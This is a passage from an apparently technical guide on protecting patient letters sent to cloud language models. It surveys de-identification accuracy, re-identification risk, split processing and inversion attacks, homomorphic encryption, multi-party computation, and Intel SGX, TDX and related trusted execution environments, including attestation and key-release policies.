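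Privacy Filter looks for eight kinds of detail, including people, addresses and dates, but not hospitals, wards or jobs. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports a similar weakness in an OpenAI detector, which found 82.5% of the dates in a set of hospital notes but only 12.6% of the healthcare organisations and none of the professions. That detector would probably have left "head teacher at Millbrook School" in the letter. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool and that medical users should test it on their own text.

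Burkin's tool runs fixed patterns, a clinical model and a general language model side by side to find identifiers, and removes whatever any of them flags. If one part fails, the tool returns nothing, which is safer than returning a partly masked letter. Nearly half of its removals were unnecessary, but these made up only 0.57% of the non-identifying text. When Burkin had the language model check its own findings, it wrongly rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers.

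Even a low miss rate can expose many letters over a month. If a letter contains 20 identifying details and the tool has a 1.1% chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.989²⁰, or about 20%. That is 40,000 of the hospital's 200,000 letters. In practice the misses would cluster, because a tool that doesn't recognise an unusual surname may miss it throughout the letter. Fewer letters would leak, but some of those would name the patient in every paragraph. Long letters are also harder to mask. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) found that three masking models' scores, which reflect both misses and false alarms, fell by 5% to 25% as the texts got longer.

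The hospital has one big advantage over these tests because it knows whom each letter is about. Before running any detector, its software can take the patient's name, date of birth and address from the record and remove every match from the letter. Burkin's tool has this feature, but the test notes came without records, so he couldn't measure how much it helps.

Staff can also tell the tool about local terms. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested masking on 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital. Stanford's TiDE, running without its usual list of patient details, missed 24% of the identifiers, OpenMed's model 20% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4%. Many of Claude's misses were local terms such as "TCH", the hospital's abbreviation. When the instructions described these kinds of terms, the number it missed fell from 61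 to 13.

Claude ran on Amazon's cloud in that experiment, so the notes had to leave the hospital's machines before anything was masked. A hospital that wants to keep names out of the cloud would need to give the same instructions to a local model.

The published miss rates may also be too low. The language models in the Texas experiment removed 414 details that the human annotators hadn't marked as identifying. An expert checked 49 of them, and all 49 were real identifiers.

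Burkin's language model has 26 billion weights and runs on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. It took 7.5 seconds per discharge summary, so a single workstation could roughly keep up with one letter every 13 seconds. But a hospital with that workstation could use the same model to write the summaries, so masking is worthwhile only if the cloud model writes noticeably better ones.

### Identifying a patient without a name

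Suppose the software masks Mrs Marsh's name but misses her admission date. If one person in 100,000 is admitted to hospital with acute intermittent porphyria each year, and the hospital group serves 500,000 people, it would admit about five such patients a year, or one every ten weeks. A letter with that diagnosis and the date 12 May would therefore almost certainly describe only one person. A parent at Millbrook School who remembers that the head teacher fell ill in mid-May could work out who it was and read the rest of her history.

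An employee of a distant vendor probably doesn't know any parents at the school, but if a thief publishes stolen letters, people who know the parents can read them.

Medical records can still identify patients after their names are removed. Palacios and colleagues cite hospital data from Washington State that listed the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no patient names or addresses. Researchers compared the data with news reports and matched 35 of the 81 patients named in them to their records.

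Software can replace calendar dates in a letter with the number of days since admission, but it can't remove the diagnosis if the summary has to mention it. A rare diagnosis could identify the patient, so it is safer not to send those letters to the cloud.

### Routing between two models

A router is a program that sends each request to one of several models. The hospital's router could send a local model any letter that comes from a sensitive clinic, concerns a diagnosis that fewer than 20 patients a year have, or causes the masking tool to report an error. Other letters would go to the cloud after masking. The router has to run in-house because a router in the cloud would receive every letter, including those that should stay local.

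Rules based on clinic and diagnosis codes are easy to check, but they miss an orthopaedic letter that mentions HIV in the patient's history. A local model could check each letter for such details, though it would also make mistakes. If 20,000 of the month's letters are sensitive and the router identifies 95% of them, 1,000 still go to the vendor. Sending every doubtful letter to the local model would reduce that number but require more local computing.

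With routing, the hospital has to secure its own server and manage a vendor's contract. Patients with the most sensitive conditions get the local model's summaries, which may be worse, so staff should test that model on these patients' letters.

Instead of the letter, the local model can sometimes send the cloud model a general question, such as whether carbamazepine is safe for someone with acute intermittent porphyria. The vendor would learn that someone at the hospital is interested in the disease, but nothing else about Mrs Marsh.

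### Split processing

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. In split processing, the hospital runs the first few layers on its own computer and sends the resulting numbers to the vendor, which runs the remaining layers. No readable text crosses the network, but the numbers must still contain the content of the letter for the vendor's layers to summarise it.

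Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, tested whether a vendor could turn the numbers back into text. They ran the first five layers of ten open-weight models on the customer's side and assumed the vendor knew those layers' weights. Their attack starts with random numbers in place of the customer's words and runs them through the same five layers. It compares the output with what the customer sent and uses the gradient to adjust the starting numbers to bring the two closer. After up to 2,000 rounds, it replaces each adjusted set of numbers with the nearest token in the vocabulary.

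The attack recovered between 92% and 99.9% of the tokens in patients' questions to doctors, depending on the model. It took less than ten minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card. The questions averaged 112 tokens, so a 2,000-token letter would take longer, but a vendor has far more computing power than one graphics card.

Running more layers locally helped a little. With half of the transmitted numbers set to zero, the attack on the smallest model recovered 99.6% of the tokens after two local layers and 76% after seven. Random noise strong enough to stop the attack on that model also ruined its answers. In one test, a question about why some people enjoy horror films produced an answer about the profitability of an investment. Fan and Wang's defence adds noise where it most disrupts reconstruction, and it damages the answers less. A hospital would still be relying on nobody finding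 a better attack. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) already describes one that reconstructs the model's answers as well as the prompts.

Training with differential privacy also uses noise, but it protects the training records, not the prompts people later send to the model. *SpliTEE* separately applies the same mathematics to the prompt's tokens.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the customer can read. A toy version for addition needs only two-digit numbers. The hospital wants a server to add 12 and 30 without learning either, so it picks two secret random numbers, 45 and 71. It adds one to each value and keeps the last two digits:

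- 12 + 45 = 57
- 30 + 71 = 101, which becomes 01

The server adds 57 and 1 and returns 58. The hospital subtracts both secret numbers, 116 in total, and gets −58. Adding 100 brings this back into the two-digit range and gives 42, the correct sum. The server receives only 57 and 1, which could stand for any pair of values.

A language model also needs multiplication. Practical schemes support both operations, but the server can multiply an encrypted number only a limited number of times before having to refresh it, a slow step called bootstrapping. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) measured 0.37 seconds per bootstrap on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. Generating a single token with GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, took 544 seconds, of which 1,072 bootstraps accounted for about 395.

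*OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on confidential AI services, puts the speed of THOR, a homomorphic encryption system, at about 0.2 tokens a second. At that rate, a 300-token summary would take 25 minutes.

Even 25 minutes is too optimistic, because THOR's speed is for reading text. *THOR* (2025) reports that BERT-base, a small model that analyses text but doesn't write it, took 10 minutes to process 128 tokens, which is the same 0.2 tokens a second. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since reported running the same task in 24.6 seconds on one GPU, or about 5 tokens a second.

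Writing is slower because the model has to run again for each new token. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took just under 100 seconds per token with Llama-3-8B. At that rate, a 300-token summary would take up to 8.3 hours, plus the time to read the letter. If each summary occupied one GPU for that long, summarizing the hospital's monthly letters would require about 2,300 GPUs. Kanpak and Unat's system lets the customer go offline while the server generates the text, but even with GPT-2 small, a summary would take about 47 hours.

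Encryption hides the content of the letter but not everything about the request. Kanpak and Unat's system reveals the length of the prompt and the answer to the server. The vendor also knows which customer sent a request and when. These details matter little for a hospital that sends letters all day, but more for a lawyer who suddenly sends a hundred documents the night before a merger.

### Secure multi-party computation

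In secure multi-party computation, the customer splits its data among several servers so that none of them can read it alone. To add 12 and 30 this way, the hospital splits each number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, again keeping only the last two digits:

| | Server A | Server B | Sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 12 | 57 | 55 | 12 |
| Shares of 30 | 88 | 42 | 30 |
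| Each server's total | 45 | 97 | 42 |

Each server adds its own shares and returns the total, and the hospital adds the two totals. Neither server can work out 12 or 30 from the numbers it holds.

The protection fails if the servers combine their shares. Splitting the data between two data centres owned by one cloud company therefore doesn't protect it, and two American companies could both receive legal demands for their shares.

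The servers can add numbers on their own, but they have to exchange messages to multiply or compare them, which makes the method slow. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, a three-server system called PUMA took about 5 minutes per token with a 7-billion-weight model. At that rate, a 300-token summary would take about 25 hours. Newer systems are faster, but most of the gains are modest. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made one of the best two-server systems 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast on smaller models.

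Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation also require the provider to run special software on its servers, so a hospital can't add them to an ordinary commercial API.

### Hiding only the multiplications

Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying numbers by the weights, and a customer can hide its numbers during that step without full encryption. For example, if a hospital's secret number is 5 and the weight is 3, the hospital adds a random mask of 40 and sends 45. The server returns 3 × 45 = 135, and the hospital subtracts 3 × 40 = 120 to get 15. The method is fast because the server does an ordinary multiplication.

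The hospital gains nothing if it has to calculate 3 × 40 from scratch to remove the mask, since it could have multiplied 3 by 5 instead. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building the masks from a table calculated once for each model, so removing them takes little computation. The customer's computer handles the remaining steps, such as comparing words with one another, and can check that the server multiplied correctly. The table depends on the model's weights, so the method suits open-weight models better than models whose weights a vendor keeps secret.

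With an open model of 72 billion weights, the customer's side took 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, or 6 to 8 seconds for a 300-token summary, not counting the time spent making the masks beforehand. These times depend on a very fast link, because the two sides exchange numbers many times for every token. A 32-billion-weight model needs 257 of these multiplications per token. If each took a separate trip over an internet connection with a 10-millisecond delay, a summary would take about 13 minutes. Merbaum and colleagues combine some of the trips, but they still recommend this mode only for computers with a low-delay connection, such as two in the same data centre. The hospital's trusted computer would then be in the cloud company's building, and the hospital would need a TEE to keep the company's staff out of it.

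## How Intel SGX and its successors isolate a computation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps the machine's operator out of a computation while the processor computes on unencrypted data, so it is far faster than homomorphic encryption. But the hospital has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

Intel's first version of hardware isolation for ordinary processors, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), reached the market in 2015. It protects an enclave, a part of one program. Newer designs protect a whole virtual machine, which makes them easier to use but requires users to trust more code. Intel decided in October 2026 to end SGX in favour of its newer design, though the two have much in common.

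### Creating an enclave

*Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, describes SGX as an attempt to protect a computation even when the operating system and hypervisor may be malicious.

Suppose the hospital group wants to run its small invoice checker on a rented machine without showing the cloud company the weights. The hospital's program asks for an enclave, and the machine builds it in four steps, which Intel's engineers McKeen, Alexandrovich and colleagues, in *Innovative Instructions and Software Model for Isolated Execution*, set out:

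1. The processor records which range of memory addresses the enclave will use and whether a debugger may look inside.
2. The operating system copies the enclave's code into protected memory in pages of 4,096 bytes. The code isn't secret at this stage, and anyone can inspect it.
3. The processor measures the code in pieces of 256 bytes, so a full page takes 16 rounds. Each round adds the piece and its position to a running hash.
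4. The processor compares the finished hash with the one in a statement signed by the developer. If they match, it closes the enclave to further loading and allows the code to run.

The finished hash is the enclave's measurement. It must cover the layout as well as the contents because the untrusted operating system loads the enclave. If a malicious operating system changed a page, put two pages at the same address or left a page out of the measurement, the hash would be different.

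The code is readable until the enclave exists, so the hospital must not put the weights in it. The hospital sends the weights later, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

### Keeping the operating system out

Whenever a program tries to read protected memory, the processor checks that it is running an enclave's code and that the page belongs to that enclave. If the operating system tries to read the page, the processor responds as though the memory didn't exist.

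The operating system still controls when the enclave runs. Before the operating system can use the processor for something else, the processor saves the enclave's working values in protected memory and wipes them from its registers, the small stores that hold values in use. The enclave later resumes where it stopped. A hostile operator can therefore pause the invoice checker indefinitely, but can't use the pause to read the weights.

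The processor encrypts data before writing them to the separate memory chips, so someone who attaches a probe to the memory gets only scrambled data. It also adds a check code that reveals tampering.

According to the documentation for Gramine, a tool for running ordinary programs inside enclaves, enclave code can access the memory of the program around it, but that program can't access the enclave's. The enclave needs this access to receive requests and return answers. But if a programming mistake makes the enclave write an unencrypted invoice to the outside memory, SGX won't stop it.

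### Checking an enclave from a distance

The hospital can't inspect the rented machine, and a dishonest operator could run an ordinary program that pretends to be an enclave. With remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which software started, so the hospital can tell a real enclave from a fake one.

The enclave first generates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it. The processor then produces a report that contains the enclave's measurement and a fingerprint of the public key. Another enclave on the same machine, the quoting enclave, checks the report and signs it with a key that Intel has certified.

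When the signed statement arrives, the hospital checks that:

- the signature leads back to Intel;
- the measurement matches the one the hospital calculated from the code it expected;
- debugging is off, because a debugger can read everything in a debug enclave;
- the processor has the current security updates.

If the checks pass, the hospital encrypts the weights with the public key and sends them. The operator relays these messages and could try to substitute its own key, but that key would not match the fingerprint in the signed statement.

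SGX's original attestation scheme would have required the hospital to contact Intel for every check. Under the newer scheme, the hospital can check the statements itself, or have another company do so, using certificates and other data from Intel's *Services to Meet Today’s Heightened Security Demands*.

Attestation can also help when the model and the data have different owners. *PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that wants to sell hospitals a model for reading X-rays without revealing its weights. The company checks the enclave and sends it the encrypted weights. Each hospital then checks the enclave itself, agrees its own key with it and sends encrypted images. The company never sees the images, the hospitals never see the weights, and the cloud provider sees neither. *PRIVADO* doesn't try to hide the model's architecture.

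An enclave loses its contents when it stops. To keep data on disk, the enclave can seal it, which means encrypting it with a key derived from a secret built into the processor. No other processor can derive that key, so sealed data may be lost if the chip fails. A hospital that seals important data needs a second copy that another machine can open.

### What the hospital still has to trust

Intel designs the processor and certifies the keys that sign every attestation. If an attacker or Intel itself used one of these keys to sign a false attestation, the hospital would send its weights to a fake enclave without noticing.

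The hospital also relies on whoever wrote the enclave's code. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the invoice checker copied every invoice to an unprotected disk, its attestation would still be valid. Somebody the hospital trusts therefore has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the result has the expected hash. This is realistic for an invoice checker with a few hundred lines of code, but much less so for a large AI framework.

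The hospital must also decide how to handle security updates. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that when Intel repairs a trusted component, all the parties must install the update before attestation can reflect it. The hospital can refuse to send data to a machine without the update, in which case the service stops until the cloud company installs it. Or it can allow a few days' grace and accept the risk of using a processor with a known flaw.

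An enclave reduces the cloud company's role, but the company still houses the hardware and can turn the machine off. It can also see which memory the enclave uses and when, and this may reveal something about the data.

### Why early SGX suited only small models

The first SGX processors had 128 megabytes of protected memory for all the enclaves on a machine. *S3ML* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that only about 93 megabytes were available for code and data, because SGX needed the rest for its own records.

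A language model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, about 110 times the whole protected memory and 150 times the usable part. Even if the enclave held nothing else, the 93 usable megabytes could hold only about 46 million weights.

An enclave can be larger than the protected memory. The processor encrypts the pages that don't fit, and the operating system moves them to ordinary memory and brings them back when the enclave needs them. This works tolerably for a program that uses a few pages at a time. A typical language model uses nearly all its weights for every token (roughly a short word), so a model with 14 gigabytes of weights would have to bring in about 3.4 million pages per token. If each page took 10 microseconds, one token would take 34 seconds and a 300-token summary nearly three hours.

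Researchers therefore worked mostly with image classifiers, which were much smaller. S3ML, a system from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group, ran models that Google had shrunk for phones. Running in an enclave made them 1.09 to 3.77 times slower, depending on the model.

In those tests, each model had a machine to itself. When Ma and colleagues started another memory-hungry enclave on the same machine, the two kept pushing each other's pages out. S3ML detected this and sent new requests to other machines until the added enclave was gone. For one small model, 99% of the answers then arrived within 36 milliseconds, compared with 101 milliseconds under the best of the ordinary schedulers and 815 milliseconds under one that took the machines in turn.

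Privado, a system by Grover and colleagues, addresses a leak that encryption doesn't prevent. Neural networks often contain a step that replaces every negative number with zero. The software the researchers studied wrote to memory only when it had a number to replace, so the pattern of writes depended on the input image. The researchers recorded these patterns for handwritten digits and trained a simple classifier on them. It identified the digit in an encrypted image 97% of the time.

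Privado rewrites such steps so that the program accesses the same memory whatever the numbers are. It also leaves out the parts of the AI framework that the model doesn't need, which cuts the trusted code by about a third. The average overhead across 11 image models was 17%, a good result for a security fix that requires no work from the model's developer. But the largest networks Privado was designed to support had tens of millions of weights, and even a small language model today has hundreds of times as many.

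### Checking an untrusted GPU's arithmetic

Slalom, published by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh in 2019, avoids the memory limit by doing most of the computation outside the enclave. As Ma and colleagues describe it, Slalom divides a neural network into trusted and untrusted parts. An ordinary GPU, which the operator controls, multiplies the inputs by the weights. The enclave does the lighter steps in between and checks the GPU's results.

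The check would be pointless if the enclave had to repeat the multiplication. Slalom uses Freivalds's algorithm, a method from the 1970s that tests a matrix product without calculating it. Suppose the enclave sends the GPU a small matrix of inputs, X, to multiply by the weights, W, and the GPU returns a matrix Y with one wrong number:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| X, the inputs | 2, 1 | 3, 4 |
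| W, the weights | 1, 5 | 2, 0 |
| Correct product | 4, 10 | 11, 15 |
| Y, the GPU's answer | 4, 10 | 11, 16 |

The enclave picks two random numbers that the GPU doesn't know, say r = (3, 7), and multiplies in an order that never requires the full product:

- W·r = (1×3 + 5×7, 2×3 + 0×7) = (38, 6)
- X·(W·r) = (2×38 + 1×6, 3×38 + 4×6) = (82, 138)
- Y·r = (4×3 + 10×7, 11×3 + 16×7) = (82, 145)

If Y were the true product, the last two lines would agree, because X·(W·r) always equals (X·W)·r. They differ in the second entry, so the enclave rejects the answer.

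A wrong answer can pass the check by chance. Here the error is 1, and the check multiplies it by the second random number, so the enclave would miss it only if that number were 0. If the enclave chose each number from 0 to 9, this would happen one time in ten. The chance is no higher when there are several errors. In any row of Y that contains an error, once all the random numbers are fixed except one that multiplies an error, at most one value of the remaining number makes the row's errors cancel out. If the enclave chooses each number from a million values, the chance that a wrong answer from the GPU passes is therefore at most one in a million.

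The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the standard method takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. A third of those 50 million are for W·r, which the enclave can calculate once and reuse as long as r stays secret.

Freivalds's algorithm detects wrong answers from the GPU but doesn't hide the inputs, so Slalom hides them with random masks, much as Maverick does. The weights are still exposed to the GPU, so the method can't keep a vendor's model secret. The method also suits image classifiers better than language models, which multiply sets of confidential numbers by each other when they compare the words in a text. Masks prepared from the weights alone don't work for that step.

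### More memory, but no freshness

Intel brought SGX to its mainstream servers in 2021 and raised the protected memory to as much as 512 gigabytes per processor, 4,096 times the old amount. A 70-billion-weight model that takes up 140 gigabytes would now fit. To make this possible, Intel gave up freshness, the guarantee that memory always returns the latest value written to it.

Suppose the invoice checker lets each supplier test only two invoices, because three tests are enough to work out its weights. The enclave keeps a count of each supplier's tests in memory. A technician with a suitable device between the processor and the memory could record the encrypted count when it is 0 and put that recording back whenever the count reaches 2. The technician can do this without decrypting the count. Without freshness, the enclave accepts the old value as valid and allows another test, so a supplier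 working with the technician can run as many tests as it likes.

Early SGX used a Merkle tree to detect when a technician replaced a block of memory with an older copy, according to documentation from enclaive, which sells confidential-computing software. Every block had a version number that changed with each write. A second layer of numbers covered groups of version numbers, a third covered groups of those, and so on up to a top level inside the processor. The technician could restore an old block and its old version number but couldn't change the top level, so the processor would detect the mismatch.

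The tree takes up memory and grows with the amount of memory it covers. In a simple tree where each number covers eight below it, 128 megabytes of memory in 64-byte blocks needs seven layers, and 512 gigabytes needs eleven. Each extra layer can require another memory read before the processor can use a block, which can greatly slow a model that reads all its weights for every token.

Server-class SGX drops the integrity tree and encrypts each block using a key and the block's address. This is fast, but an old copy of a block put back at the same address decrypts without error. The same value at the same address also always encrypts to the same ciphertext, so someone who records memory traffic can see when a value returns. Researchers have used this in attacks, and Intel (2025) treats such physical attacks as outside what its technology is meant to stop.

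The processor still prevents the operating system and other programs from replacing protected memory, so an attacker needs physical access to do that. This trade-off is reasonable for a hospital mainly worried about hackers and other cloud customers, but less so for one that wants protection from the cloud company, whose technicians can open the server.

### Confidential virtual machines

Even with large memory, SGX was not easy to program. Developers had to split their software into trusted and untrusted parts or run all of it on a special layer such as Gramine. An enclave can't open a file through the operating system and trust the result, because the operating system may return false results.

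A confidential virtual machine extends the boundary to include the guest operating system, which runs inside the virtual machine. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). A diagram in Intel (2024) shows each protected machine with its own memory key and unmodified applications inside. The hospital could install Linux, vLLM and an open-weight model much as it would on any rented machine.

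The cloud company's hypervisor still starts and stops the virtual machine and decides how much memory it gets. But it has to make changes through the TDX module, software that Intel signs and the processor runs in a separate mode. The module tracks which memory belongs to which virtual machine and rejects requests that would expose that memory.

AMD, Intel's main competitor in server processors, built its protection around virtual machines from the start. Its current version, SEV-SNP, gives each virtual machine its own key and uses a small security processor on the same chip to manage the keys and sign attestations. A table in memory records the owner of every page, and the main processor checks it to stop the hypervisor from changing or replacing a page. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) presents Intel's retreat from SGX as an admission,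 after nine years, that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies.

A confidential virtual machine is more convenient than an enclave, but it requires trusting more software. An enclave for the invoice checker might contain a few hundred lines of the hospital's own code and some libraries. A confidential virtual machine contains a Linux kernel, whose full source runs to tens of millions of lines, although any one machine uses only part of it. A flaw in the kernel, the model server or a forgotten background program inside the virtual machine could expose the letters. The version of vLLM that accepted requests without a key at one address would still do so inside a confidential virtual machine.

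SGX also protects an enclave's memory from the operating system's administrator, while TDX and SEV-SNP allow anyone who can log in as the virtual machine's administrator to read its memory. This may be fine if the hospital employs that person. A vendor that runs its model in a confidential virtual machine on a customer's hardware, as Google does with Gemini, has to build the machine so that the customer can't log in.

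Attestation also becomes more complicated. One hash can identify a small enclave, but a virtual machine starts in stages, loading firmware, then the kernel, then the applications. The hardware signs measurements of these stages, and the hospital needs an expected value for each measurement it relies on. Every routine Linux update changes some of these measurements. If nobody updates the expected values at the same time, a good machine fails the check, and staff may be tempted to turn the check off.

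### Protected GPUs

A language model needs a GPU to run at a useful speed, and neither SGX nor the original TDX protects data on one. The GPU is a separate device with its own memory, so a confidential virtual machine that used an ordinary GPU would have to send it the letters and weights in readable form.

NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its data-centre GPUs with the H100. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine first requests a signed attestation of the GPU's hardware and firmware. The driver and GPU then establish keys and encrypt everything they exchange. The GPU decrypts the data on arrival, processes it in its own memory and blocks the host from reading that memory.

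The H100 doesn't encrypt its main memory or check it cryptographically, so its protection against tapping depends on physical difficulty. The memory sits in the same package as the processor instead of on removable modules. An attacker would have to take the package apart, which is much harder than attaching a device to a server's memory slot.

The virtual machine can't normally let a device access its protected memory directly, so it has to put encrypted copies of the data in a shared area for the GPU to collect. The extra copying takes time. Intel's TDX Connect extends TDX so that a virtual machine can check a suitable device, accept it into the protected area and exchange data with it directly. Intel (2026) advertises this as end-to-end protection for AI workloads. TDX Connect needs support from the processor, the GPU and the software on both sides, so a hospital renting a machine should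 ask whether all of them have it.

With a protected GPU, the hospital has to check two attestations and trust two manufacturers. If it checked only the virtual machine, it could send its letters to a genuine TDX machine attached to a GPU with confidential mode turned off.

| Design | What it isolates | What must be trusted besides the chip | Does memory stay fresh against a physical attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
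| Early SGX | Part of a program, with about 93 MB of usable protected memory | The enclave's code and libraries; Intel's quoting enclave | Yes |
| Server-class SGX | Part of a program, with up to 512 GB per processor | The same | No |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The guest operating system and everything installed on it; the TDX module | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The guest operating system and everything installed on it; AMD's security firmware | No |
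| NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode | Work on the GPU and its traffic with the virtual machine | NVIDIA's firmware and driver; everything in the virtual machine | No cryptographic check, but the memory is hard to reach |

### The end of SGX

On 9 October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX from its Xeon server processors, after previously telling customers it had no plans to do so. The last generation with SGX will be Diamond Rapids, which Roach expects to go on sale in 2027 (*Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and concentrate its future work on TDX.

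The decision follows what customers were already doing. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, lists Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud and Alibaba Cloud among the services that offer TDX, and points out that adapting software to SGX becomes a burden when a company runs thousands of virtual machines. Few organisations will miss SGX for running language models, because the models had already become too large for it.

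A hospital with an SGX system can keep using it, and can still buy new machines for it after Diamond Rapids is released. But if the hospital bought a machine in 2028 and planned to use it for six years, Intel's security updates might end before the six years were up. Flaws discovered after that would stay unpatched. Attestation would still confirm that the right code had started, even though the processor might no longer protect it.

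Intel has published a guide to moving from SGX to TDX and to confidential containers, which package one application and run it inside a small protected virtual machine. Moving involves more than reinstalling the software. Antipov warns that organisations that use SGX to verify particular pieces of software will have to rethink their design and check that it still meets their requirements.

Moving the hospital's invoice checker from an enclave to a virtual machine would mostly involve three tasks. Staff would have to replace the enclave's single measurement with the expected values for the virtual machine. Before switching off the old enclave, they would have to use it to decrypt any sealed data and send them to the new machine, because the new processor can't derive the old key. They would also have to decide how much of Linux the invoice checker needs, since they would have to trust everything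 they leave in.

This last job matters most for the small programs that SGX suited best, such as those that only hold encryption keys. A key-holding enclave can be short enough for one person to read in a day. In a general-purpose virtual machine, the same program would sit inside the protected boundary with an operating system too large for anyone to read in full. A stripped-down system with no login and only the network service it needs would reduce the amount of code inside the boundary, though not to the size of the enclave.

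Intel will also have to replace its own use of SGX in TDX attestation. In the 2024 design, a quoting enclave on the host uses SGX to sign statements about the virtual machines. Processors after Diamond Rapids will need another way to sign them, and hospitals that check TDX attestations today should expect to update their software when the new method arrives.

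## Setting up a protected AI workload and measuring its cost

A hospital can rent a machine with TDX in a few minutes, but it gains little until it checks the machine and keeps its secrets from unchecked machines. In their NIST draft of May 2026, Bartock and colleagues divide this work into four stages, numbered 0 to 3. Their example is a small model that predicts whether a patient is at high risk of diabetes.

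The model is encrypted, and the key is withheld from the machine that will run it. A program called a key broker releases the key only after the machine passes attestation, a check in which the hardware signs a record of which software started. One of the three authors works for Intel, and the example uses Intel's processor, attestation service and key broker. A hospital with AMD machines would need other components but would follow the same steps.

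### Stage 0: Renting a protected machine

The hospital first chooses a cloud company and a type of machine. Bartock and colleagues use a small Microsoft Azure machine with TDX, give it no public internet address and log in through an Azure gateway. The machine has no GPU. The diabetes model doesn't need one, but a letter summariser normally would.

Staff can easily rent the wrong kind of machine by accident. Bartock and colleagues tell readers to pick Azure's "Trusted launch" setting, which by itself protects how a machine starts but not its memory. Staff can catch this mistake by checking the machine's start-up log for confirmation that Intel TDX memory encryption is active. A dishonest cloud company could fake the log, so the hospital still needs attestation.

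### Stage 1: Choosing who checks the machine

A verifier checks the hardware's signed measurements and issues its own signed result. Bartock and colleagues use Intel's verification service, but the hospital could also use the cloud company's.

The cloud company's service is convenient, but a hospital that uses it is taking the company's word about its own machines. *Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) recommends that such a service run inside a TEE that an outside party has attested, or that customers use an outside verifier for everything. Staff have to check who signed the result, because no error message appears when a cloud company verifies itself. Intel's service has a milder form of the same problem, since Intel also makes the chip, but a hospital that uses TDX has to trust Intel anyway.

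A verifier can also accept a machine's claims about itself without checking them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta's service for summarising WhatsApp messages had this flaw before launch. The check accepted the patch level that the firmware reported about itself instead of reading it from AMD's certificate, so a machine with old, flawed firmware could have passed as up to date.

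Large services often put a gateway in front of their servers to distribute the work. If the gateway decrypts incoming connections, it can read the letters, and the hospital's software may be unable to attest the server behind it. Staff can detect this by checking whether the key that secures the connection matches the key in the attestation.

### Stage 2: Writing the rules for the key

The key broker checks the verifier's result against a policy, a list of conditions the machine must meet. Bartock and colleagues say that a policy may require an approved version of the model, current firmware and verified hardware. Their sample policy is much weaker, because it requires TDX but includes no code measurements. It also sets enforcement of up-to-date firmware to "false", although they write beside it that the machine must be current. Any program on a genuine TDX machine, even a malicious program,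 could satisfy this policy.

The example takes other shortcuts too. It keeps passwords in an unencrypted file, doesn't check the broker's security certificate, and allows the broker to run on the same virtual machine as the model, which is the machine the broker is supposed to check. The example comes with a warning about the password file and an explanation that the demonstration was meant to be simple. But busy programmers copy samples, and a copied policy would work without errors at launch, so they might not notice that it is insecure.

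Staff can test the policy by changing one harmless line in the application, starting the new version on a protected machine and requesting the key. If the broker sends it, the policy isn't checking the code. They should repeat the test with an old version withdrawn because of a security flaw. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, warns that an attacker can start a withdrawn version, obtain the key with its valid attestation and then exploit the flaw.

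Even a strict policy can't detect changes to unmeasured files or settings. Trail of Bits found that the protected machine in Meta's service loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurements. An attacker could have used those settings to insert code without changing the attestation. To avoid this, the hospital's programmers can list every file and setting the machine reads at start-up and note which measurement covers each one.

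The hospital must also decide where to store the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

- **The cloud company's key service** is the easiest to use, but the cloud company could bypass its own rules. A thief who took over the hospital's administrator account could also edit the policy and decrypt everything.
- **A key store on the hospital's own machine** removes both of those risks. The hospital then has to build it securely, connect it to the cloud over the internet and make sure it checks attestations correctly.
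- **A key store inside a TEE** creates the key in protected memory and never lets it out. Some virtual-machine TEEs have no permanent storage, however, so a restart could destroy the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key store for very risky models offline until someone needs it. A hospital could do the same, because a summariser needs its key only when it starts. But if the machine restarted on a Saturday night, the hospital would get no summaries until somebody reconnected the key store.

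### Stage 3: Releasing the key and running the model

The key release in Bartock and colleagues' example has six steps:

1. The application creates a pair of keys inside the protected machine and includes the public key in its request for attestation.
2. Intel's service checks the hardware's statement and returns a signed result that contains the public key.
3. The application sends this result to the broker and asks for the model's key.
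4. The broker compares the result with its policy. If everything matches, it asks the key store, which applies separate rules of its own.
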